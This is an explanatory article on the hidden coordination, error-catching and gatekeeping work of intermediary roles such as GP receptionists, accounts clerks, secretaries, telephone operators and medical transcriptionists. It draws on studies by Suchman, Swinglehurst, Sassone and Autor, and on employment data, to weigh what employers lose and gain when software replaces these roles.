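# What organizations lose when AI replaces intermediary roles: hidden work, error-catching and informal checks

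## What do people in intermediary roles do beyond their job descriptions?

People in intermediary roles pass work, information or requests between other people, or between people and a system. They include secretaries, payroll clerks, receptionists, transcriptionists, customer support staff and many middle managers. Computers took over parts of these jobs in the late twentieth century. Employers are now giving more parts, and sometimes whole jobs, to artificial intelligence (AI), software that can read a message, draft a reply and act on an instruction. Whether an organization loses anything when it replaces these workers depends on what they actually did.

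An intermediary may coordinate, catch errors and act as a gatekeeper between receiving something and passing it on. Coordination means fitting different people's tasks together. For example, a secretary who learns that a speaker's train is late might swap two agenda items and warn the colleague who now has to go first. Error-catching means noticing a mistake and correcting it before it goes further. A payroll clerk might see 80 hours on a timesheet that normally shows 8 and call to check before paying. Gatekeeping means deciding which requests, people or documents go forward, and stopping or questioning the rest. A receptionist does this when they hear a caller describe chest pain and send for an ambulance instead of offering an appointment on Thursday.

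Job descriptions for intermediary roles leave out much of the work. Ban, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* that British general practices, the family-doctor surgeries of the National Health Service, still advertise for receptionists with "people skills" and "preferably some IT knowledge". The receptionists they hire process repeat prescriptions, give patients their blood test results and help decide who sees a doctor first. This is hidden work, meaning work that an outcome depends on but that no job description, budget or performance measure records.

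The argument over whether this work matters predates current AI. In the 1990s, Microsoft founder Bill Gates predicted that computer networks would connect consumers directly to producers and remove the "friction" of sales people, brokers and travel agents. Ehrlich and Cash (1999) replied in *The Invisible World of Intermediaries* with studies of librarians and customer support analysts. They found that customers, employers and even the intermediaries' own managers often could not see the expertise involved, and that users still needed that expertise when they had direct access to information.

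### Fitting other people's work together

When people divide a project into tasks, somebody has to fit the tasks back together. The sociologist Anselm Strauss named this coordinating part of hidden work "articulation work" in *The Articulation of Project Work* (1988). It means putting together tasks, sequences of tasks and whole lines of work so that the work keeps flowing. In practice, this involves scheduling, chasing, reconciling and repairing. One of Strauss's examples is a mountaineering expedition. Besides climbing, its members buy and maintain equipment, gather information about the route, handle publicity, keep accounts, and rearrange who does what when conditions change.

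Everyone on a project does some articulation, or coordinating work. Strauss distinguished explicit articulation, which an organization assigns to a coordinator, from implicit articulation, which people do without being assigned it. His example was the "unsung" secretaries of research projects, who do a great deal of implicit articulation. An employer who cuts a coordinator's job knows that someone else must take over the coordinating, but may not realize this when cutting a secretary's job. Strauss offered the scheme only for projects and thought that other kinds of work probably needed other models, but researchers have since applied the term "articulation" to everyday office and hospital work.

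According to Star and Strauss (1999) in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, managers can miss this work because nobody sees work directly. People see indicators of it, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators they choose determine which work they notice. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, an introduction to the journal issue that carried their article, summarizes the ways they thought work becomes invisible. Employers may treat the worker as a non-person, as usually happens to domestic servants. The worker may be visible while the work fades into the background, as much of nursing does. Or the organization may know both the worker and the work only through numbers, which is especially likely in clerical jobs. A manager who knows an accounts clerk only by the number of invoices processed each day can't tell from that number that the clerk questioned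 one of them.

### When the written procedure runs out

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, recorded some of this work in the summer of 1979, in an accounting office that paid suppliers for several sites of a large corporation. Designers of office systems at the time treated clerical work as carrying out prescribed steps, which they hoped to automate. Suchman (1983) used the recorded conversations to examine that assumption in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*.

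The office's procedure had seven steps. The purchasing department issued a purchase order and sent a copy to Accounting, which filed it. The receiving department ticked off the goods on its own copy of the order as they arrived, then forwarded that copy. When the supplier's invoice came by mail, a clerk matched it with the other two documents and checked prices, quantities, tax and part numbers. If there was no discrepancy, payment began, and the clerk filed all three papers behind a copy of the check.

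The case that Suchman followed began with a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The clerk could not simply pay it, because the office first had to establish that the supplier's claim was legitimate, and the file was a mess:

- The original purchase order was missing.
- A receiving document listed all eight items as received.
- The invoices in the paid file covered items 3 and 8 only, so six items looked unpaid.
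- The supplier nevertheless maintained that payment for items 6 and 7 would complete the order.
- Packing slips for items 1, 2, 4 and 5 hung from an invoice that listed item 8 alone.

The clerk and the accounting supervisor worked on it together, talking as they read. They reasoned that there must have been a payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the supervisor began searching the folder of past payments to that supplier while the clerk rechecked the papers on the desk. Someone at the supplier had said by phone that the overdue bill was the third invoice on the order. The clerk could already count three invoices without a missing one, for item 3, for item 8, and now for items 6 and 7 together, which seemed to rule out the payment they were looking for.

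Then the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a page 2 and that page 1 was missing. Page 2 charged $117 in tax, which was too much for the three units listed there at $156. Page 1 must have billed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company had already paid it. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page in return. If the clerk and supervisor had read the file literally, they would have concluded that the company still owed money for items 1, 2, 4 and 5.

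None of this is in the seven steps. The sixth step applies when the audit finds no discrepancy, and no step covers what to do when it finds one. In Suchman's view, adding steps would not have solved the problem, because a procedure specifies the outcome and not how to reach it. The clerk and supervisor used the procedure as a picture of what the finished file should look like. They arranged payment as if the record were complete and filled in the papers afterwards. Suchman did not consider this fakery, because making the record orderly is how the staff account for themselves under the procedure. But once the missing papers arrive, the file looks much as it would have if nothing had gone wrong, so anyone who studies the office later cannot easily tell that the staff had to repair it.

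Suchman offered this one episode from one office as suggestive and gave no count of how many files had such gaps. She also judged full automation of the work "neither possible nor desirable", but that judgment concerned the systems of 1983 and does not settle what a current AI model could do with the same papers.

### Safety work at the reception desk

*Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2011) gives a better idea of how common such exceptions can be. It looks at how British receptionists handle prescriptions that patients renew without seeing a doctor. These account for up to three quarters of all drugs prescribed in general practice, and around half of all registered patients rely on them. Software already automates part of the routine by storing each patient's list of approved repeat drugs, warning of over-use and under-use,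 and printing the form for a doctor to sign.

Two of the researchers spent 395 hours in four urban practices. They shadowed 56 reception and administrative staff, along with doctors, nurses and managers, and asked people to talk through tasks while doing them, since workers often cannot describe a routine from memory. The team then compared the written protocol, the staff's account of the routine, and what the observers had seen.

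More than half of the requests were exceptions. The drug was not on the patient's list, or was listed with a different name, dose or due date. Receptionists handled these requests using what they knew. They matched brand names to generic ones, phoned patients about unclear requests and kept notebooks of what they had learned on the job.

At Clover, a patient phoned for more co-codamol, a painkiller that contains codeine, and the screen showed a note about possible over-use. The clerk remembered an earlier conversation with the doctor about this patient and started typing a new query. An administrator at a nearby desk overheard and called out that the patient had made an urgent request to the out-of-hours service at the weekend. The clerk found no record of it on the computer, concluded that nobody had scanned the letter yet, and left a note to look again later that day. A software warning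 could not have alerted the clerk to the weekend request, because the system held no record of it.

Some receptionists doubted that doctors read prescriptions properly before signing them, so they did their own checks. The observers saw them look up when a patient on blood pressure drugs last had a reading and whether it was acceptable. They also saw receptionists decide whether a patient on antidepressants needed to see someone. The practices neither recognized nor paid for these checks, and doctors were often unaware of what reception staff contributed.

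The informal decisions that people make in these roles can also create risks. At Elm, the software warned that a patient was taking too little olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia. A receptionist explained that they did nothing about under-use, and entered "aware" to clear the message. Receptionists at Beech dismissed over-use warnings unless the figure passed 175 percent, a threshold they applied on their own judgment. At Dale, a receptionist issued tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, on the evidence of an empty box from the hospital pharmacy. The drug was nowhere in the patient's prescribing record, but the receptionist was confident that the doctor would sign. Swinglehurst and colleagues saw potential for serious errors in asking doctors to endorse what a receptionist has already started.

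Taking the discretion away also had drawbacks. Clover's clerks referred every exception, about half of all requests, to a doctor. One clerk had learned on a course that potentially addictive drugs should not generally be on the repeat list. The clerk saw that they often were, but did not feel able to raise it.

Beech managed the problem best. Its protocol required receptionists to refer anything they were unsure about, using a printed slip with room to suggest a course of action. Doctors walked through reception on the way to their rooms and answered questions, so receptionists learned from each query. At Elm, most receptionists did not know that a protocol existed. They stuck notes reading "OK to give?" on the forms, and the doctor could not tell from these what investigating they had already done.

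The researchers did not count the errors that receptionists caught, missed or introduced, so their study establishes that the safety work exists but not how many patients it protects. Some errors certainly get past the combined defenses, since Litchfield, Gale and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, cite an error rate of 4.9 percent for repeat prescriptions.

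### What patients complain about

General practice receptionists handle prescriptions as well as appointments. Ban and colleagues reviewed 29 British studies, most of them based on interviews or observation, and found that whenever requests outnumber appointments, receptionists triage patients, or sort them by urgency. Receptionists do this using their own judgment of clinical need, usually without structured support, yet two of the studies found doctors who regarded the task as non-clinical. Burrows, Gale and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the clinically orientated roles of the general practice receptionist*, add that receptionists are not required to have formal training for any of this. New receptionists generally learn from existing ones.

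Patients often see receptionists as an obstacle. In the reviewed studies, they were reluctant to describe symptoms to a receptionist and did not trust receptionists' decisions. Some believed that receptionists hid available appointments to protect the doctors, or that "care navigation", the practice of steering patients to other services, existed solely to keep them away from a doctor. Administrative staff accounted for about 43 percent of upheld complaints in primary care in 2014/15, more than any other staff group, according to Litchfield and colleagues. The figure is a poor measure of their conduct, because front-desk staff also face patients' frustration over a shortage of appointments they did not cause. Receptionists themselves reported anxiety over the clinical parts of the job and confidence in the administrative parts.

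But the complaints have some basis. Receptionists do ration access, and Litchfield and colleagues cite research in which receptionists judged patients partly by appearance, accent and ethnicity, which affected the access those patients got. A wrong refusal is also as hard to trace as a prevented error, because a patient who gives up on the phone and stays at home may never appear in the practice's records. Any defense of an intermediary role that counts its unrecorded benefits should count these refusals too.

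### Formal controls and informal checks

A formal control is a check that rules require people to make and record, such as matching order, receipt and invoice in Suchman's accounting office, or a doctor signing a prescription. An auditor can ask for proof that it happened. An informal check happens without a rule, because a person sees the work and can question it, as the administrator at Clover did when she called across the room.

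In both studies, the formal control depended on informal work. The accounting office could not complete its audit until two people had pieced the file together. A doctor who signs a prescription without reading it satisfies the rule, but any protection then comes from the receptionist who looked up the blood pressure reading. A designer who automates the process from its written rules will keep the matching and the signature. The informal checks are not in those rules, so they can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

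Informal checks are not necessarily better than formal ones. Nobody can audit them, and they depend on what one person happens to know and whether that person dares to speak, as the silent clerk at Clover shows. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of the researchers, said in Queen Mary University of London's *Research shows GP receptionists are unsung heroes* that good care can depend as much on receptionists' practical judgment as on the safety features built into computer systems. That may be true, but the study measured neither, so it cannot show that the two matter equally.

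### Why cost studies miss this work

To estimate what a role is worth, an employer usually starts by listing its tasks and the time each one takes. That list leaves out the errors the role prevents. When a clerk stops an overpayment, the file looks like any other, without the bank entry, dispute and possible write-off that would otherwise let someone add up the loss later. The accounts therefore show the clerk's exact salary but not the losses the clerk prevented, so it is easy to assume there were none.

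Task lists also describe the standard case. Suppose a clerk handles 100 requests, half of them standard requests that take one minute each and half exceptions that take five. The even split is close to what the observers saw in the prescribing study, but the times are invented. Timing only the standard requests would give an estimate of 100 minutes for work that actually takes 300. If software takes over the standard requests, it removes half of the cases but only a sixth of the working time.

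Directory-assistance operators at the American telephone company US West helped callers turn vague requests into answerable ones, according to Nardi, although managers thought of the work as routine. *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* (Muller, 1999) compared methods of analyzing that work. Nardi relates that designers who had a typical or "canonical" call in mind produced a poor, partly automated system. Muller's team then had the work described in sessions that used simple visual tools, and redesigned the exchange between machine and operator. The new version did better with customers and operators and saved time on each inquiry. Muller wrote that standard task analysis had failed because such techniques "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out."

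Sometimes nobody does an analysis. Nardi recounts a last attempt, in September 1997, to save Apple Computer's corporate library by showing it to a senior executive. The executive responded, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" and the library closed. The story shows how such decisions get made, but Nardi doesn't estimate what Apple lost, so we can't conclude from it that this decision was wrong.

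### Hidden work that a better process would remove

Much hidden work exists only because the process is bad, and it ought to disappear when the process is fixed. Beech's receptionists printed out emailed requests because the email program did not connect to the clinical system. One receptionist called getting forms signed the worst part of the job, and patients gain nothing from having staff wait near a doctor with a pile of paper. Even the accounts clerk's skillful reasoning was a response to the loss of an invoice's first page, which could not happen with an electronic invoice.

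Litchfield and colleagues proposed to study receptionists' work using value stream maps, a manufacturing tool that sets out every step in a process so that a team can find the steps that add nothing. Some evidence suggests that taking a task away from receptionists can help. A federation of practices in Ealing, West London, moved repeat prescribing from receptionists to pharmacy technicians working under a pharmacist. In interviews for *Pharmacists in general practice*, the receptionists reported less work, fewer complaints about medicines and a safer process. These are impressions rather than error counts, and the task went to people with more training rather than to software. Still, the receptionists were glad to give up the task, and they were well placed to notice if anything had been lost.

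Whether a better system can prevent an exception depends on its cause. Better software can match a brand name to a generic one, and a shared record would show the practice the tamoxifen prescribed by the hospital. But no redesign will stop a patient from using painkillers at twice the expected rate, and a person or system still has to notice and decide what to do.

The harder cases are steps that look wasteful but may prevent errors. Litchfield and colleagues include "duplications/redundancies" among the things to look for in their maps. Swinglehurst and colleagues say that one way rigid electronic systems can threaten safety is by removing redundancy, where two people separately check the same process. If a receptionist looks up a blood pressure reading that the doctor is also supposed to look up, the map would show a duplicated step, but that step is wasteful only if the doctor always looks.

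## Where did office work go when computers replaced secretaries and clerks?

Employers have removed intermediary roles on a large scale before. From the 1980s onward, managers with personal computers began doing much of what secretaries, typists and filing clerks had done for them. Computers eliminated part of the old work. The rest became displaced work, meaning work that remains after an employer removes a role and passes to someone else, such as a colleague, a manager or a customer. How much an employer saved depended on how much work was displaced and who took it on.

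### One memo, before and after

Suppose a manager in the 1960s wants to tell thirty branch offices about a new limit on travel expenses. The manager dictates a memo. In offices of that period, according to the journalist Rowland Manthorpe in *The case of the disappearing secretary*, a secretary took the words down in shorthand, typed them up, made copies, collated the copies by hand, sent them out and filed one. Letters also needed a signature. Manthorpe's mother, who trained as a secretary after leaving school in 1972, put each typed letter in a blotter book for her boss to sign and hand back. If the boss wanted a change, somebody typed the page again.

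When NASA revised a manual, someone had to find every copy in the building and replace the old page with the new one. Clerical and administrative staff made up 15 to 18 percent of NASA's civil service workforce in the mid-1960s, as it prepared the Apollo missions.

In an office with networked computers, the manager types the memo, corrects it on the screen and sends it to a mailing list.

| Step | 1960s office | Office with networked computers |
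|---|---|---|
| Composing | Manager dictates | Manager types |
| Taking down the words | Secretary, in shorthand | Nobody |
| Typing and layout | Secretary | Manager |
| Correcting | Manager marks the page, secretary retypes it | Manager, on the screen |
| Copying and collating | Secretary or clerk | Nobody |
| Delivery | Mailroom staff | Email system, which technical staff maintain |
| Filing and finding | Secretary or filing clerk | Mostly software, with the manager searching |
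| Second reading before it goes out | Secretary, while typing | Nobody, unless the manager asks |

Shorthand, retyping, collating and most filing have disappeared, and hardly anyone would want them back. Managers and professionals took over typing and layout, along with many tasks unrelated to producing documents. Manthorpe's list includes arranging meetings, answering the phone, booking flights and filing receipts after a trip. Other work moved to new specialists. Technical staff run the email system, and human resources and compliance departments took on administration that an office's own clerks might once have handled.

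Verbatim minute-taking disappeared even though no computer of the time could do it. Manthorpe cites a 1996 report by the British Institute for Employment Studies, which found that full minutes were giving way to a few bullet points, often taken down by managers. Verbatim minutes had made sense when every manager had a secretary who knew shorthand. Once the secretaries were gone, offices decided they could manage without a full record, which AI transcription is now bringing back.

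The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. A secretary who typed the memo also read it, and could ask whether the new limit was really $15 a day and not $150. The employment and cost figures that follow don't include the value of this informal check.

### What the employment figures show

About as many Americans do clerical work now as in the early 1980s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages* lists 16.4 million clerical workers in 1983 and 18.2 million in 2002. The Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population* lists 16.4 million workers in office and administrative support in 2025.

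But total employment grew from 101 million to 163 million over the same period, so the clerical share of employment fell from 16.3 percent in 1983 to 13.3 percent in 2002, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 10.1 percent in 2025. Among employed women, the share fell from 29.7 to 15.1 percent. If clerical work had kept its 1983 share, about 27 million Americans would be doing it now, some ten million more than there are.

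These comparisons are rough because the government redesigned its survey in 1994 and the 2025 category does not match the older one exactly. The older category is also broad enough to include bookkeepers and bank tellers, as Hunt and Hunt point out in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*.

Secretaries became much rarer. The Daily Herald's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, an Associated Press report from July 2026, puts the number of secretaries and administrative assistants at about 3.5 million in 2004 and 2.1 million in 2024, based on survey data. The Department of Labor's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* gives a higher figure for 2024, 3,453,100, but it counts jobs rather than people and includes legal, medical and executive secretaries, so it isn't comparable with the survey figures. Typists declined most steeply. Manthorpe reports about 45,000 typists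 and word processor operators still at work in the United States, down from 250,000 around 2000.

Clerical employment was slow to decline. It was higher in 2002 than in 1983, although personal computers had been spreading through offices for most of that time. Manthorpe argues that the economic boom of the 1990s increased demand for administrative coordination faster than computers reduced it. Within a single office, the change could feel sudden. Manthorpe's mother went on maternity leave in 1982 and came back to find the bosses doing their own typing, "seemingly overnight".

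Administrative work also came back under other names, such as human resources, business operations and compliance. Official figures show that the number of executives, administrators and managers nearly doubled between 1983 and 2002, from 10.8 million to 20.6 million. This is consistent with such a shift but does not prove it, because the group also includes many people whose jobs never involved clerical work, and no official table tracks a task from one job title to another.

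The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other major group, though only 4 percent of the group's jobs. The projection assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, and current AI makes that a serious possibility.

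### Managers doing support work

Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured how bosses spent their workdays after their secretaries left, which employment figures can't show. He began the research in 1985 to find out what new office computers were worth to the companies buying them, and in 1992 he published the results of twenty case studies in departments of five large American corporations.

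Sassone recorded how much work people did and how much skill each task required. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the main results in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. Managers and professionals spent a surprisingly large part of their time on tasks that lower-paid employees could have done. In one corporate marketing department, senior professionals spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. At a large commercial bank, corporate bankers spent more than a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

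Sassone then compared a typical department with one whose staff spent more time on work that matched their skills. He calculated that the typical office could save over 15 percent of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer managers and professionals and more support staff. He called the tendency of skilled people to drift into support work the "Law of Diminishing Specialization".

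*Are Managers Managing?* (Christian Science Monitor, 1990), an earlier report on Sassone's five-year study of 1,563 employees, similarly said that middle managers spent only about a quarter of their time managing. They spent roughly a third of their week on support tasks and unproductive activities. Sassone attributed this to companies replacing secretaries with personal computers and to support staff losing their jobs in cycles of boom and bust.

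That second cause makes the study hard to use as evidence about computers. If a company lays off secretaries in a recession, managers will do more support work whether or not they have computers. Separating the two causes would require data on what the same managers did before the computers arrived, which the published figures don't include. Twenty case studies in five large corporations also can't represent American offices in general, and small firms, where one person does a bit of everything, may look quite different.

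The savings are also calculated, not measured at companies that hired more assistants. Some of the time might not be recovered, because delegating takes time too. A marketing professional who hands a chart to an assistant has to explain what it should show, review the draft and ask for changes, which could take longer than making a simple chart themselves. Even so, the study is good evidence that highly paid staff can end up doing a large amount of support work without this appearing in the accounts.

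### How much work must software eliminate?

Suppose an employer cuts the job of an assistant who costs $35 an hour and works 40 hours a week, saving $1,400 a week. Any work the software doesn't eliminate falls to managers who cost $100 an hour. Fourteen hours of their time costs $1,400, so the employer saves money only if the software eliminates more than 26 of the assistant's 40 hours.

This assumes that managers do the leftover work at the same speed as the assistant. In general, let *a* be the assistant's hourly cost, *H* the assistant's weekly hours, *m* the manager's hourly cost, and *s* the number of hours a manager needs for what the assistant did in one. The employer breaks even when the leftover work, measured in the assistant's hours, equals *aH* / (*ms*). The answer changes a lot with *s*:

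| Assistant's hourly cost | Manager's speed | Leftover work at break-even | Work that software must eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | Same as the assistant's | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| $35 | Half the assistant's | 7 hours | 33 hours |
| $35 | Twice the assistant's | 28 hours | 12 hours |
| $22.82 | Same as the assistant's | 9.1 hours | 30.9 hours |

A manager might take longer than an assistant to book a complicated trip, because the assistant does it every week and the manager does it twice a year. But the manager might produce a short letter faster, because typing it directly saves the time spent dictating, checking and signing. The last row uses the median pay of American secretaries and administrative assistants in May 2024, from the Department of Labor. Lower-paid assistants are harder to replace profitably, because cutting their jobs saves less while a manager's hour costs the same.

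The example leaves out the price of the software and employment costs on top of pay. Each $100 a week spent on software reduces the leftover work that managers can absorb by an hour, and the added employment costs would raise both hourly figures. If the leftover work goes to a colleague who also costs $35 an hour and works at the same speed, the employer saves money on any hours the software eliminates, before paying for the software.

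Most managers earn a fixed salary, so the employer pays nothing extra for the 14 hours. The budget shows a saving of $1,400 a week, but managers work later or leave some of their management work undone. This is even harder to see when fourteen managers each lose one hour. In Sassone's marketing department, two of the senior professionals together would have spent over 16 hours a week on charts. At $100 an hour, that time would cost more than the assistant in the example.

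### Why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators

The memo and the break-even example treat office work as a list of tasks that an employer can reassign one at a time. Reassigning a task can be difficult when other parts of the business rely on the person doing it. The American telephone company AT&T is an extreme case. Its operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a narrow task that looks easy to automate. A machine to do it existed in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and retired its last manual exchange in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

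Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic telephone switch. The story goes that the local operator was married to a competing undertaker and was redirecting Strowger's calls. If so, he was responding to an intermediary who abused her control over which calls went through.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to examine why the company took so long to replace telephone operators with mechanical switching. The company had reasons to automate. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Big cities therefore needed more operators per customer as they grew. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce. Its engineers expected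 mechanical switching to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent.

But operators did much more than connect calls, and AT&T had built the rest of the business around them:

- **Billing.** The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the ticket from which the company billed the customer.
- **Prices and regulation.** Operators were the main cost that varied with the number of calls. Machines turned much of that cost into capital investment, which changed the company's accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.
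- **Numbers, directories and handsets.** In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial with only digits could not handle a name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let callers spell the start of it. It also had to issue new numbers, directories and telephones.
- **Help for customers.** Operators assisted people who did not know a number, had a bad line or needed the emergency services. Exchanges had to find other ways to provide this.
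- **Buildings and staff.** Exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes whole new buildings. They hired workers to maintain the machines, and temporary operators to keep the service going until the changeover.

Customers also had to take over part of the operator's job. AT&T used newspaper and radio announcements, film previews and in-person demonstrations to teach them to dial. Some were annoyed at having to place their own calls, and Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some business customers may have hired secretaries to do it for them. If so, those businesses were now paying for work that the telephone company had paid operators to do.

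Feigenbaum and Gross attribute only part of the delay to these connections to other parts of the business, which best explain why AT&T was slow to start. The company's tests in the early 1900s showed no worthwhile savings or improvement in service, and mechanical switching took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. After 1919, the main obstacle was cost. Machines paid off in large cities but not in small exchanges, so dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, then took nearly four more decades to cover the rest.

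Smaller companies that competed with AT&T adopted Strowger's system much earlier, especially in rural areas where they could not easily staff a switchboard all night. This suggests that the same machine can be simple to introduce in one business and very disruptive in another. AI will not necessarily take a century to replace anyone, since an employer can install software without rewiring a building. The list of things that depended on the operator is still relevant, however. An employer who wants to replace a receptionist or payroll clerk could draw up a similar list before deciding, and would probably find entries that have nothing to do with answering the phone or running the payroll.

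### One bank, one technology, two results

AT&T had to change its business to suit the machine, but managers often have a choice about what to do with the work a machine doesn't do. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied that choice in two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. They held 25 interviews with workers and managers, watched each department for about ten hours, and obtained the managers' records of pay and productivity. Both departments began using the same technology in 1994. Cameras photographed every check, anyone with permission could open the picture on a computer, and software tried to read the amounts.

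The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits, about 2.8 million checks a day. Before 1994, a proof machine operator handled a whole bundle alone. The operator removed the staples, keyed in each amount, added them up, compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the mistake if they did not match. By 1999, software could read 57 percent of the checks, and the bank had split the rest of the work into three jobs. Check preparers removed staples for $9.51 an hour. Keyers typed in the amounts the software could not read and earned bonuses for speed and accuracy. Image balancers, most of whom had been proof machine operators, looked for errors for $11 an hour. The department needed 53 people for every million checks, down from 67.

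Autor and colleagues suspect that the tasks had been kept in one job because passing bundles of paper checks from desk to desk took time. Once several people could look at the same check on their screens, the work was easy to divide.

The software also produced a new kind of error. Sometimes it misread an amount without flagging it, and an employee or customer had to notice later. These mistakes were expensive to fix, so the bank adjusted the software to minimize the total cost of processing, including corrections.

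Upstairs, other clerks dealt with the roughly 3 percent of checks that needed individual attention for reasons such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests and signature verification on large checks. Each type of problem had its own group of clerks. A customer short of cash might write several checks and then ask the bank to stop them, which could lead to an overdraft, a stop payment and a signature check. Three clerks would each search for the same paper check, and none of them could see the whole problem. The bank sometimes charged the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee by mistake, and when the customer went to a branch to complain, the branch had nobody upstairs to call.

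The vice-president in charge asked the clerks what irritated them about the job. They wanted to divide the work by customer rather than by type of problem, so that one clerk would deal with everything on an account. The bank agreed and gave them 80 hours of training. A clerk who saw a stop-payment request could then expect a wrongful overdraft charge and prevent it, which was in effect an informal check that the old jobs had made almost impossible.

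The managers introduced the new arrangement before the cameras were ready, and its effect surprised them. The department had needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. After the reorganization it needed 530, with everyone still using paper. Adding the images brought the number down to 470. Two thirds of the reduction came from rearranging the jobs and one third from the technology. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour after inflation, and the bank began to recruit college graduates for work that high school graduates had always done.

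The technology may still have contributed to the first two thirds, because managers might not have reorganized without knowing that the cameras were coming. But other banks bought the same equipment and kept the narrow jobs, so the equipment did not force banks to combine them. This evidence comes from one bank, and most of the figures come from its own managers. Autor and colleagues also don't report error counts from before and after, so we know that both floors needed fewer people but not whether customers encountered fewer mistakes.

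### What office workers gained

Losing some of their work did not hurt secretaries and clerks. A manager at Cabot Bank said that before the change upstairs, people "checked their brains at the door", and 30 percent of the staff left every year. Because of that turnover and the growth of the business downstairs, the bank cut positions without layoffs. High school graduates looking for their first job at the bank did lose out, because it had eliminated 180 upstairs positions of the kind they used to fill.

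Manthorpe's mother hated being a secretary. She describes sexual harassment as normal, and one of the worst parts of the job was taking dictation from a boss who could not put a sentence together. The 1996 British report found that younger secretaries disliked the subservient role and were much less willing to put up with difficult executives. Some welcomed the move into coordinating larger teams. Computers made documents faster to produce and far easier to correct, but the same report found that employers then expected documents to be better and more accurate.

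For other office workers, the computer made the job worse. Manthorpe quotes a 1986 Washington Post article in which managers gave workers extra assignments because the new machines were faster, and some companies used computers to monitor the people working at them. Manthorpe also reports the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson's explanation of why some clerks gained and others did not. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks lost mostly data entry and basic bookkeeping to computers and kept the problems that needed judgment. Fewer people held the job by 2018, but their wages rose. Wages fell for inventory clerks, who lost the skilled part of their work, such as pricing goods, and kept mostly physical tasks that almost anyone could do.

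## How much protection is lost when a second checker is removed?

The secretary who typed a manager's memo also read it, so offices lost a second reading when managers began typing their own. Nobody measured the loss at the time. Hospitals have better data because several people work on a medical note and researchers can compare the versions. When two checkers make unrelated mistakes, the share of errors that gets past both is one checker's miss rate multiplied by the other's, but the share is higher when they tend to miss the same errors.

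### A formula for the errors that escape

Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 mistakes a year on expense claims. A clerk catches 90 percent of them and passes on 100. A manager then catches half of those, so 50 escape. In general:

errors that escape = errors made × (1 − first catch rate) × (1 − second catch rate)

A checker's catch rate is the share of errors it removes from those that reach it. Suppose a clerk with a 90% catch rate checks work containing 1,000 mistakes, and a manager then catches half of those that remain, so 50 escape. If the company drops the manager's check, 100 escape. If it drops the clerk's check instead and the manager still catches half, 500 escape.

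The manager in this example catches 50 mistakes a year with the clerk there and 500 without, at the same catch rate. The number of mistakes someone catches depends on how many reach them, so it is a poor measure of their skill. An employer who sees that a manager finds only one mistake a week might conclude that the manager's check is worthless, when the number is low because the clerk catches most mistakes first.

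The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong comma. It also leaves out the mistakes that checkers add, so a catch rate calculated from error counts before and after a check reflects errors caught minus errors added.

### What transcriptionists caught in 217 medical notes

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organizations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers transcribed each recording themselves, replaying it at different speeds, and compared their transcript with the note after each stage. Two practicing physicians decided which errors were clinically significant,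 meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Stage | All errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 |

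Many of the software's errors were harmless, such as "cereal" for "serial", but one draft gave a 17-year-old patient's age as 70, and another changed "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" (a tumor) to "adequate evaluation".

Based on the error rates, the transcriptionists caught about 95 percent of the software's errors (1 − 0.4/7.4), and the physicians caught 25 percent of those left (1 − 0.3/0.4). The raw counts, which avoid the rounding, give 94 and 29 percent. A physician who received the software's draft directly would have to catch 96 percent of the errors to leave the same 328.

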